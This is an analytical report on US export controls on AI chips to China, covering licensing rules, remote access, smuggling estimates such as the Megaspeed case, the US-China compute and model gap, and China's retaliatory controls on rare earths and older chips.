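The government reversed its decision in July, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a deal with China over rare-earth magnets. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from permitted chip sales to China. Critics doubted that this was legal, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control law forbids fees for license applications. Nvidia sold few H20s afterward because Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying them.

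President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has 6.7 times the H20's TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on January 15. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

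These limits fit existing chips. AMD's MI325X, which the rule names alongside the H200, has a TPP of about 20,900 and memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second. To qualify, a chip also had to be on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so Nvidia can't design a new chip to fall just under these limits, as it did with the A800 and H20 under earlier ones.

An exporter has to meet several conditions to get case-by-case review:

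- **Volume:** The combined TPP of a product's exports to China and Macau can be at most half of what American customers have received since its launch.
- **American supply:** Sales to China must not delay American orders or take foundry capacity from chips for American users.
- **Security:** The Chinese buyer must screen its customers, and the exporter must list expected remote users from China and seven other places. Military and intelligence users may not have access.
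- **Testing:** An independent American laboratory must check a sample from each shipment in the United States.

The volume condition could still allow very large sales. If American customers had received a million H200s, Nvidia could apply to send China 500,000. That is ten times the computing power that the Diffusion Rule would have let Brazil or India import in three years without further assurances.

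The testing condition also helps the government collect money, because it brings chips from Taiwan into the United States before they go to China. A presidential proclamation of January 14 placed a 25% tariff on such imports. Taxing the chips as imports avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports. The proclamation's stated reason is different: the United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs (Federal Register, 2026). But a tariff on chips that soon leave for China does little to reduce US dependence on foreign manufacturing.

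The January rule applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. The presumption of denial remains for direct shipments from other countries and for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so Alibaba could have a better chance of getting H200s for a data center in Shanghai than for one in Singapore.

### Chinese companies abroad

The retreat from the Diffusion Rule had also created doubt about those subsidiaries. The rule had moved the 2023 licensing requirement for the most powerful chips into its own worldwide requirement, and some exporters asked whether the 2023 requirement still applied. On May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that it did. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) says that a company with a parent in China needs a license wherever it operates. Legitimate data-center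 operators could keep using the chips they already had until further notice.

The guidance did not stop a Chinese company from renting chips that someone else owned. Using chips in another country's data center over a network, known as remote access, had been outside the rules since a BIS opinion of January 2009. BIS reasoned that a company providing computing power over a network was not exporting anything, and it confirmed this view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

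On November 16, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to close this gap. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the rule's text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which is very unusual for an export rule. The rule came days after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of acting too slowly against Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for diverting Nvidia chips to China.

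The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies to data centers "wherever located" if they provide enough computing power to companies from embargoed countries. A Norwegian data center with a large Chinese customer would need a license for new chips. The rule covers exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, so it does not appear to cover chips that never leave the United States. Press summaries disagree about the rule's reach. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes restrictions on data centers in embargoed countries.

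The license requirement starts when a data center provides such companies with more than 12 million TPP. That is about 760 H100s or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, less than 1% of the size of the largest training clusters. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit also applies across data centers that share work over a network, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting one cluster across buildings. A Chinese company could perhaps still rent 700 H100s at each of several unconnected sites. It would struggle to train a large model that way, but it could run smaller models for many users.

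A data center also needs a license if it takes on such a customer after receiving its chips. Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the limit when the rule took effect on November 19 have 90 days to get a license. If they continue without one after mid-February 2027, they risk losing access to future chips. The rule exempts computing power used only to recommend products, videos or posts, if the data center files the required reports.

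BIS reviews license applications case by case, so it could still allow a lot of this business. The rule's effect will depend on how many licenses BIS grants and on whether data center operators can find out who their customers really are. Operators have to check for indirect Chinese ownership, which a chain of shell companies could hide.

A second part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies based in the United States are exempt if exporters report the shipments. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) states that exporters must do this monthly. Microsoft can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter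 licensing.

Singapore and Malaysia have responded cautiously. Singapore is discussing the rule's scope with American officials and looking for ways to give legitimate businesses "trusted access" to advanced chips. Malaysia points out that it has required permits for exports and transshipments of powerful American AI chips since July 2025, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026). Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expects tighter American rules to reduce demand for AI computing in Southeast Asia's data centers and thinks Malaysia could suffer most (박, *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*, 2026).

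The rule also makes it harder for designers in countries subject to chip licensing to have advanced processors made abroad. Since January 2025, foundries and packaging companies have had to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless they have specific evidence that it isn't, and the new rule gives these designers fewer ways to overcome that presumption. The new rule also formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule.

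BIS is accepting comments on the November rule until January 19, 2027, and may change it. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the 12 million limit and the way it combines data centers. The law firm also thinks some of the rule's claims about the legality of past rentals are contestable.

### Should the United States sell or refuse?

Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang, who resigned in November 2026, was the best-known opponent of the controls. He argued that Chinese sales paid for American research and that a ban would give Huawei a huge market. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. The chip industry's trade group, SIA (2025), also links American economic strength and national security to leadership in chips.

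The revenue argument against the controls is weak at present. China provided $17 billion of Nvidia's revenue in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, or 13% of the total. Nvidia's total revenue grew by more than 60% the next year despite the H20 ban. As long as packaging and memory limit production, Nvidia could sell most of its China-bound chips to other buyers. A fall in demand elsewhere would make the Chinese market more valuable.

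The argument that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American technology is stronger. Most AI developers write software for Nvidia's chips, and moving it to Huawei's takes work. If Chinese companies keep using American chips, the United States can still cut them off later, and Huawei has fewer customers to pay for its research and improve its software. CSET predicted in 2023 that tighter controls would push Chinese companies toward domestic suppliers.

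But China's government can also decide whether Chinese companies stay dependent on American chips. It condemns the controls as an abuse of national security, and it discouraged companies from buying the H20 even after the US allowed sales. It already wanted a domestic chip industry, and the H20 ban gave it more evidence that American supplies could stop at any time. If it lets companies import H200s only until Chinese chips are good enough, the sales will help those companies in the meantime without creating lasting dependence.

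Supporters of refusing sales to China include the Biden administration's export control officials, many members of Congress from both parties, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, says that the best American AI chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Supporters argue that more computing power would directly help China's military, intelligence services and leading AI companies.

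China's memory shortage strengthens the case against selling it H200s for now. At its late-2025 production rate, CXMT could supply memory for about 115,000 Ascend accelerators a year. Half a million H200s would equal more than four years of that output, even if an H200 were no faster than an Ascend chip. If CXMT reaches the rate expected for the end of 2026, the same shipment would equal about nine months of output. Refusing to sell will therefore matter less as China's memory production grows.

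Diplomacy also affects the decision. Trump suggested in November that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, and said he understood "both sides of it," according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The president can change license policy by regulation, which is useful in trade talks but makes long-term planning hard for chipmakers and their customers. One Senate bill would let Congress review licenses for sales of advanced AI chips to China, which would leave the president less room to use those licenses in bargaining.

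## How the controls leak and what they have achieved

American AI chips still reach Chinese developers, partly through smuggling and partly through routes that were legal until recently. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. Even so, China has less than a tenth of the world's AI compute. Its best open models are only months behind the best American ones, so the controls have probably limited how widely Chinese companies can run AI more than how capable their models are.

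### How chips and computing power reach China

Smuggling usually starts with a legal sale. A company in a country that can import American chips buys servers, declares that it will use them there, and sends them on to China. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes two versions. In the simpler one, a shell company buys modest numbers of chips from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company, buy far more chips directly from server makers, and send only some of them to China. A cloud company has a working data center to show inspectors, so missing servers are harder to notice.

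Chinese companies have also bought chips through their foreign subsidiaries, helped by the year of doubt over whether these purchases still needed a license. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) cites one unnamed person in the supply chain who estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips went out this way. Nvidia said the government's clarification in May 2026 changed nothing for its own sales because the Commerce Department had already told it about the license requirement in a letter.

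With remote access, the chips never enter China. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) summarizes a *New York Times* investigation that tracked shipments by Aivres, a California server maker. Aivres belongs to Inspur, a Chinese company on the US Entity List, but is not on the list itself. Between April 2024 and February 2026, it exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia, and ByteDance, Alibaba and other Chinese customers ended up using the servers remotely. More than $3 billion of these exports were computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At typical server prices, $3 billion buys the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s, so Aivres's Blackwell exports alone were nearly a third as large as Epoch AI's estimate of all smuggling.

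### Estimating the smuggled total

Smuggling grew quickly once the controls tightened. In October 2023, CNAS (2023) guessed that only hundreds of controlled chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would be smuggled into China that year. Its 2025 study estimated that around 140,000 were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

CNAS got this figure by simulating both kinds of smuggling many times, with uncertain inputs such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders. As a rough check, it searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The quantities sellers gave implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, although sellers may well exaggerate.

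Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total number of diverted chips through 2025 from both ends of the trade. At the export end, public allegations of missing or diverted chips add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, which count each chip by its speed relative to an H100. Epoch AI lowers this number to account for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raises it to account for undetected cases.

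The estimate of total smuggling depends most on the detection rate. Suppose that 130,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China. If investigators and journalists have found 10% of all smuggling, the total is 1.3 million. At 25% it is 520,000, and at 80% it is about 160,000. Epoch AI uses this range of rates, with a median of 25%, and estimates a total of 530,000. The 25% figure is partly based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not be a good guide to chip smuggling.

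At the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. For 2024 it assumes 38–150 vendors, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. This method gives 700,000 H100-equivalents, and combining the two methods gives 660,000.

| Estimate | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | H100-equivalents through 2025 |
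|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its vendor model from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how many chips a typical vendor sells, the error would affect all three. The estimates also leave out remote access, which may have become the larger route.

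CNAS calculates that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases, while BIS had a yearly enforcement budget of about $55 million. Enforcement has since increased, and the Justice Department counted 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations by November 2026.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the best-known suspected case. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since its founding in 2023, and that Nvidia's inspections found servers holding the equivalent of about 86,000. Some or all of the other 50,000 may have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage or at sites the inspectors did not visit.

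The United States and Singapore have both investigated Megaspeed. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), the Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. American officials then inspected the company together with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang.

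Singapore had started its own investigation in February 2025. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), the servers passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and police wanted to know whether they had gone on to another country. In February 2026 the police found too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offense over the export declarations. But they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information about her role, so they warned her and barred her from returning. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

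Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so its police can act only on breaches of Singaporean law, such as false declarations. They also needed information from Supermicro, an American server maker, but the ministry complains that the company cooperated little and that American authorities gave limited help despite repeated requests. A smuggling case that crosses three or four countries can stall if any of them is slow to share its records.

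On November 23 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It has hired an American law firm to count all its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

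On December 8, prosecutors accused Shuwei Shao, a Chinese electronics executive, of conspiring to divert servers to China, partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). The charge extends a case from March over $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers. The central allegation, according to *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (James Farrell, 2026), is that Supermicro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, told a broker to buy more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese front company and ship them to Megaspeed. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and another defendant signed a plea agreement in September. Prosecutors have not charged Alice Huang.

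Nvidia has become more cautious about defending its former customer. Jensen Huang, whom the board reinstated as chief executive in late November, wrote to House investigators that Megaspeed had not diverted chips "to the best of my knowledge." Hanson's *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* (2026) notes that two days later he told the Senate only that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. He also acknowledged for the first time that smugglers were getting advanced Nvidia chips into China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

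No court has decided whether Megaspeed's missing chips went to China, and the answer affects the national estimates. The chips account for about 40% of the H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of allegations, although its model allows that none may have reached China. Epoch AI also treated Megaspeed and the Supermicro case as separate, but the December charges connect them. The double-counting is probably small, at about 8,000 chips if each of the 1,000 servers held eight.

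### The compute gap

Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had roughly 9% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents made up 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's, the world had about 22 million and China about 2 million.

The American share is less certain. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) placed about 75% of the computing power of known AI clusters in the United States and 15% in China, but it covered only 10–20% of the world's total. If the United States still had three-quarters at the end of the year, it had about eight times as much as China. These figures are based on where the chips are located, but Chinese companies also rent capacity abroad, and American data centers serve customers all over the world.

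Probably more than half of China's stock is foreign-made. Chinese companies legally imported H20s equal to about 220,000 H100s before the April 2025 ban, and these and the smuggled chips make up more than two-fifths of the total. The rest of the foreign-made share is A800s and H800s that Nvidia sold to China until late 2023. Many of Huawei's own chips also contain stockpiled Korean memory and processor dies that TSMC made for a front company. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for tighter controls, claims that China depends on the West for over 90% of its AI compute, but that was more plausible when Huawei could make only 200,000 chips a year.

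Legal sales had added little by early 2026. Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China two months after President Trump agreed to allow their export, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

### Why the model gap is smaller

Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than China's share of compute would suggest. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. In October, Epoch AI put the gap between open and closed models in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

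These comparisons only approximate the gap between the two countries, because American labs have stronger models that they have not released and Chinese labs may also hold some back. Access to chips does not guarantee a good open model. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

A large difference in compute can turn into a short delay because the frontier moves so fast. The compute used for training has grown about fourfold a year. Epoch AI researchers also estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance every eight months or so, which is a gain of 2.8 times a year. Multiplying the two gives growth in effective compute of about 11 times a year. If a developer uses the same methods as the leader but has *g* times less compute for training, its delay is roughly

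delay in years = ln *g* / ln 11

An eightfold gap in compute corresponds to a delay of about ten months. A three-month delay corresponds to a 1.8-fold gap, and a delay of six and a half months to a 3.7-fold gap. Chinese developers are therefore doing better than their country's total compute would predict.

One reason is that no company trains a model on a whole country's chips. American compute is spread across many companies, and much of it is used to serve users rather than train models. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s in less than two months, not counting earlier experiments. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips would be enough for more than 300 such clusters. Controls would need to have almost no leaks to stop a determined lab from assembling one.

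Chinese labs have also worked hard on efficiency. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and it does much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process. Labs that follow the leaders also save compute because they can see which approaches worked and skip many of the failures.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, saves even more. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers, throws out the bad ones and trains its own model to reproduce the rest. A model that learns to reason by trial and error may make many failed attempts for each success. Distillation lets the developer skip those attempts and train on finished solutions.

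DeepSeek compared two ways of training a 32-billion-parameter model in its R1 paper (2025). It trained one copy by large-scale trial and error and another by distillation, using about 800,000 examples prepared mostly with R1, its much stronger reasoning model. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the copy trained by trial and error solved 47% and the distilled copy 73%. The teacher was DeepSeek's own model, so the experiment shows how well distillation works but not how much Chinese labs have gained from American models.

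In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Chinese officials reportedly defend distillation as a standard technique. Reuters reported in November that an American official considered it the main reason for China's progress, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation keeps Chinese developers dependent on American models, so the gap could widen again if American companies stopped selling access to their best models or got better at detecting distillation. It works best on skills that a model can show in its answers, and it may raise benchmark scores more than performance on unfamiliar work.

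### The gap in running models

Distillation helps much less with serving users than with training. A developer trains a model once but uses computing power for every answer, so a company with twice as many users needs about twice as many chips, unless it has idle capacity or finds a more efficient model. China has about 17% of the world's people and 9% of its AI compute.

The behavior of Chinese companies also suggests a shortage of chips. ByteDance and Alibaba were using billions of dollars' worth of servers in Southeast Asia, although computing at home would have been simpler. They bought large numbers of H20s, which were useful mainly for running models. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) argued that the H20 had much better memory than Chinese chips.

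Not all the evidence points to a shortage. The *Financial Times* reported in September 2024 that Nvidia chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. Small Chinese data centers had more capacity than customers at the time, so the shortage may have been in large modern clusters. Chinese developers can also spread their models by publishing the weights and letting users supply the chips. For example, an American company that runs the Chinese model Kimi in its own data center uses no Chinese compute.

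The gap is therefore probably larger in deployment than in model quality, but there is no good public measure of how much AI each country runs. The deployment gap may also affect model quality, because developers increasingly use AI agents for their own research, and a lab that can run fewer agents may improve its next model more slowly.

### The missing comparison

The effect of the controls can only be estimated roughly, because no one can observe how China would have developed without them. Nvidia said in November 2023 that China and a few other newly restricted countries had been providing 20–25% of its data-center revenue. If China had acquired 20% of the world's AI compute, it would have had about 4.4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 2.2 times its actual stock. By the formula above, lacking those chips would delay its models by about four months.

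This estimate is fragile. It assumes Chinese labs would have put the same share of the extra chips into training and used the same methods. With plenty of chips, they might have worked less on efficiency. China's government might also have restricted American chips anyway, as it did when it discouraged companies from buying the H20. And the estimate measures the effect of controls with large leaks, so it is little help in predicting what stricter ones would do.

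Comparing China with other countries doesn't settle the matter either. European and Japanese companies could buy American chips freely, but none of their models rivals the best Chinese ones. China's engineers, investment and large market evidently matter a great deal, and would have helped it with or without the controls.

The evidence that controls slow China is strongest for compute. Smuggled chips have sold for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which buyers would be unlikely to pay if they had good alternatives. According to CNAS, only two of the 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 with known training hardware used Chinese chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and that money had never been the issue. He had little reason to invent this, though he may also have been asking Beijing for support.

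The argument that controls mainly spur Chinese progress depends more on what happens in the future. Beijing was supporting its chip industry before the controls began, so the industry's growth alone doesn't show that the controls caused it. Better evidence would be companies choosing Chinese chips when they could freely buy American ones at a similar price, or Chinese chipmakers advancing faster than they had planned before the controls. Efficient training methods are weaker evidence, because Chinese labs publish many of them and American labs, with far more chips, can use them too.

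The controls could leave China with less compute in the 2020s but a stronger chip industry in the 2030s. If so, any judgment of the controls depends partly on how much the next few years matter for AI.

The November rule on remote access will test the controls better than most events have. If the government refuses licenses to many of the foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies, labs that depend on rented American chips will lose capacity, while labs with their own chips in China will not. If the labs that rent then release models later or limit their services, that would suggest that the controls slow China. If they switch to Chinese chips within a few months and keep pace, the case for the controls would be much weaker.

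## China's controls on minerals and older chips

China refines nearly all of the world's gallium and over 90% of the rare earths used in magnets. Since 2023 it has responded to US chip controls and tariffs by restricting exports of these and other minerals. In 2025 its licensing requirements for rare-earth exports halted production at some foreign car plants, and a dispute over a Dutch maker of two-cent chips halted production at others. China and the United States have suspended their harshest recent measures until January 2027.

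### Why refining gives more leverage than mining

Rare earths are 17 metals with very similar chemistry. Most are fairly common in the earth's crust, but they occur mixed together, and separating them is difficult. A refinery dissolves the ore in acid, mixes it with a solvent that takes up one element slightly more readily than its neighbor, separates the two liquids, and repeats the process. If each stage doubled the ratio of one element to the next, it would take ten stages to go from equal parts to 99.9% purity (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Real plants need hundreds because they have to separate many elements and recover most of each one.

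The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks* that China mines about 60% of the world's magnet rare earths, refines more than 90% and makes almost 95% of permanent magnets. Roughly 30% of the world's supply is therefore mined elsewhere but refined in China. A new mine outside China does little to reduce a magnet maker's dependence on China if the ore is still refined there.

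Hardly anyone mines gallium on its own. Refiners recover it while processing bauxite, the ore of aluminum, which is about 50 parts per million gallium. In *Gallium*, a summary for the US Geological Survey (USGS), Schnebele (2026) estimates that the world's bauxite contains over a million tons of it. The world produced about 900 tons in 2025, 99% of it in China. Kazakhstan, Hungary and Germany stopped producing it between 2013 and 2016. China can make 1,600 tons a year, so it could increase supply enough to undercut a new competitor.

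Germanium comes mostly from zinc smelting and coal ash, and China produces about 60% of it. Supplies of such byproducts depend on smelters that run mainly to produce other metals. The IEA warns that copper, zinc and lead smelters outside China are under financial strain because the fees they earn for processing ore have collapsed. If a zinc smelter that recovers germanium closes, that source of germanium is lost too.

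### Where the minerals are used

An AI accelerator is mostly silicon and contains very little of these minerals. The minerals matter more for chipmaking machines, the equipment around accelerators in data centers, and weapons.

| Mineral | Chips and data centers | Chipmaking tools | Military equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Lasers for optical links, power converters | Little direct use | Radar transmitters |
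| Germanium | Layers in advanced transistors, optical fiber | Little direct use | Infrared lenses |
| Dysprosium, terbium | Some motors | Magnets in lithography machines and ion implanters | Motors in aircraft and missiles |
| Samarium | Little direct use | Magnets in some tools | Magnets that work at high temperatures |
| Yttrium | Little direct use | Linings of etching chambers | Heat-resistant engine coatings |

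Gallium nitride can handle higher voltages and more heat than silicon, so a radar built with it can transmit more power from the same area and detect targets farther away. Schnebele finds no effective substitute for gallium compounds in many defense uses.

Chipmaking tools need rare earths such as dysprosium and yttrium. Dysprosium helps magnets stay magnetic as they heat up. Yttrium compounds protect etching chambers from the fluorine plasma inside, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. If China cut off supplies, a fab could keep using its existing magnets for years, but toolmakers would have trouble building new machines and some spare parts.

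### Licenses and bans, 2023–2025

In July 2023, days after the Netherlands announced its controls on DUV machines, China said exporters would need licenses for gallium and germanium starting August 1. Chinese customs recorded no exports of either metal that August. The price of gallium in China rose from $240 a kilogram in June 2023 to $420 in October 2024, according to USGS's *Gallium* (2025). Exporters had to name a committed user for each shipment, which made it hard for foreign traders to rebuild their stocks.

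On December 3, 2024, a day after the United States restricted HBM exports, China banned sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials such as synthetic diamond to the United States. It also tightened checks on graphite exports and barred all sales of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to American military users.

The gallium ban was widely evaded. Schnebele estimates that American imports of gallium metal rose from 11 tons in 2024 to 25 tons in 2025, although the ban was in force until November. Buyers paid about 30% more per kilogram. Producers outside China made only about nine tons of new gallium that year, so much of the American supply was probably Chinese metal resold through other countries, with some from scrap and old stocks. Such trade is hard to police because a single shipping container could carry all 25 tons.

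The rare-earth controls of April 4, 2025, did more damage. Two days after President Trump announced large tariffs, China began requiring licenses for seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium, samarium and yttrium, and for magnets containing them. Exporters needed a license for every destination, so an American buyer could not get around the rule by ordering through Japan. Officials also processed applications slowly. In May, China exported 1,238 tons of rare-earth magnets, 74% less than a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week that month, and Suzuki stopped making one of its models in Japan.

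In May the United States had also told the main suppliers of chip design software to stop selling to China. After talks in London in June, China approved more magnet exports and the United States lifted the software restriction, which showed that China could use minerals to get an American technology control removed. Magnet exports were above their 2024 level by August.

### The October 2025 rules

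On October 9, 2025, China published a set of controls on rare earths, battery materials, superhard materials and related technology. The most important one, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), would have required foreign companies to get Chinese licenses for trade between other countries. This could have closed the kind of gap that had weakened the gallium ban.

The notice covers certain magnets and the parts that contain them. It also covers sputtering targets, blocks of material from which a machine knocks off atoms to coat a wafer. A foreign company would need a license to export such an item in any of three cases:

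- The item was made abroad, and controlled rare earths from China account for at least 0.1% of its value.
- The item was made abroad with Chinese technology for mining, refining or recycling rare earths or for making magnets.
- The item came from China in the first place.

Under the 0.1% test, $2 of Chinese dysprosium would bring a $2,000 motor under the rule. A $200 million EUV machine would need to contain $200,000 of controlled rare earths, so a spare motor might need a license when the whole machine did not. It is also unclear whether the rule would cover finished machines at all. The list of controlled items mentions only parts, components and modules, but a form attached to the notice seems to include any product that a buyer can use on its own.

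Each seller would have to give the next buyer a declaration of the share of Chinese rare earths. A Japanese magnet maker would pass this form to a German motor maker, which would pass it to ASML. ASML would use it to decide whether to apply for a license. If it applied, China would learn who bought the motor and what for.

The notice tells officials to refuse licenses in principle for foreign military users and for companies on China's control lists, including subsidiaries they at least half own. They would decide case by case if the item was for any of the following:

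- developing or making logic chips at 14 nm or below
- developing or making memory with 256 or more layers
- equipment, testing tools or materials for making such chips
- AI research with potential military uses

The layer count describes flash memory, which stores files, so that limit does not cover HBM. But leading-edge processors are well within the 14 nm limit. Beijing could have delayed parts for TSMC's new fabs in Taiwan or Arizona without banning anything. It could also have treated much of the research on general-purpose AI models as potentially military.

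According to China Daily, the ministry defended the rules by saying that foreign organizations had passed Chinese rare earths to military users, and that this had harmed China's security and undermined efforts to stop weapons proliferation. The United States uses similar arguments to justify its chip controls, and its rules are similar too. The American content limits below come from BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*.

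| | United States | China, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic content that puts a foreign product under the rules | Over 25% of its value for most destinations, over 10% for a few; any amount for some chipmaking tools | 0.1% of its value or more |
| Foreign products made with domestic technology | Foreign direct product rule | Listed items made with Chinese rare-earth technology |
| Limits for advanced chips | Logic at 16 or 14 nm and below; flash with 128 or more layers | Logic at 14 nm and below; memory with 256 or more layers |
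| Subsidiaries of listed companies | Covered if at least half owned (now suspended) | Covered if at least half owned (now suspended) |
| Help from the country's own citizens | License needed to help advanced Chinese chip plants | License needed to help foreign rare-earth plants |

China's 0.1% limit is far lower than the usual American 25%, but rare earths make up such a small share of most products' value that a 25% limit would have covered almost nothing. The United States sets no minimum share for some chipmaking machines bound for China if they contain certain American chips. Both governments control an input that costs little and is hard to replace.

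Lawyers and analysts disagree slightly about how new this was. White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* calls it the first time China had applied its export controls to trade between foreign countries. Geopolitechs points to an earlier case, reported in South Korea. In April 2025, China wrote to South Korean manufacturers telling them not to send products containing its heavy rare earths to American military contractors.

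Nobody knows how well China could have enforced the rules. German customs officers would not check for Chinese dysprosium on Beijing's behalf, and laboratory tests can rarely prove where a refined metal came from. China's main sanction would have been to stop supplying companies that broke the rules, which would have worked best on those with no other source. The parts covering foreign-made goods were due to take effect on December 1, but China suspended them about three weeks earlier.

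### Nexperia and the two-cent chip

As the rare-earth dispute grew, a separate one began over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Nexperia makes diodes, transistors and simple logic chips, which do jobs such as switching on a motor or protecting a circuit from a voltage surge. It sells more than 100 billion of them a year for about $2 billion, or roughly two cents each. It makes most of its wafers in Europe, but about 70% of its shipments went through a packaging and testing plant in Dongguan, China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*.

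The United States put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. On September 29, 2025, BIS published the affiliates rule, which extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed companies, including Wingtech's subsidiary Nexperia. Dutch court documents show that American officials had warned in June that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, to get an exemption.

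On September 30 the Dutch economy minister took the power to block major decisions at Nexperia, using a 1952 law that no government had used before. He said he feared Europe would lose the company's technology and production, and his ministry denied acting on American orders. An Amsterdam court suspended Zhang and restricted Wingtech's control.

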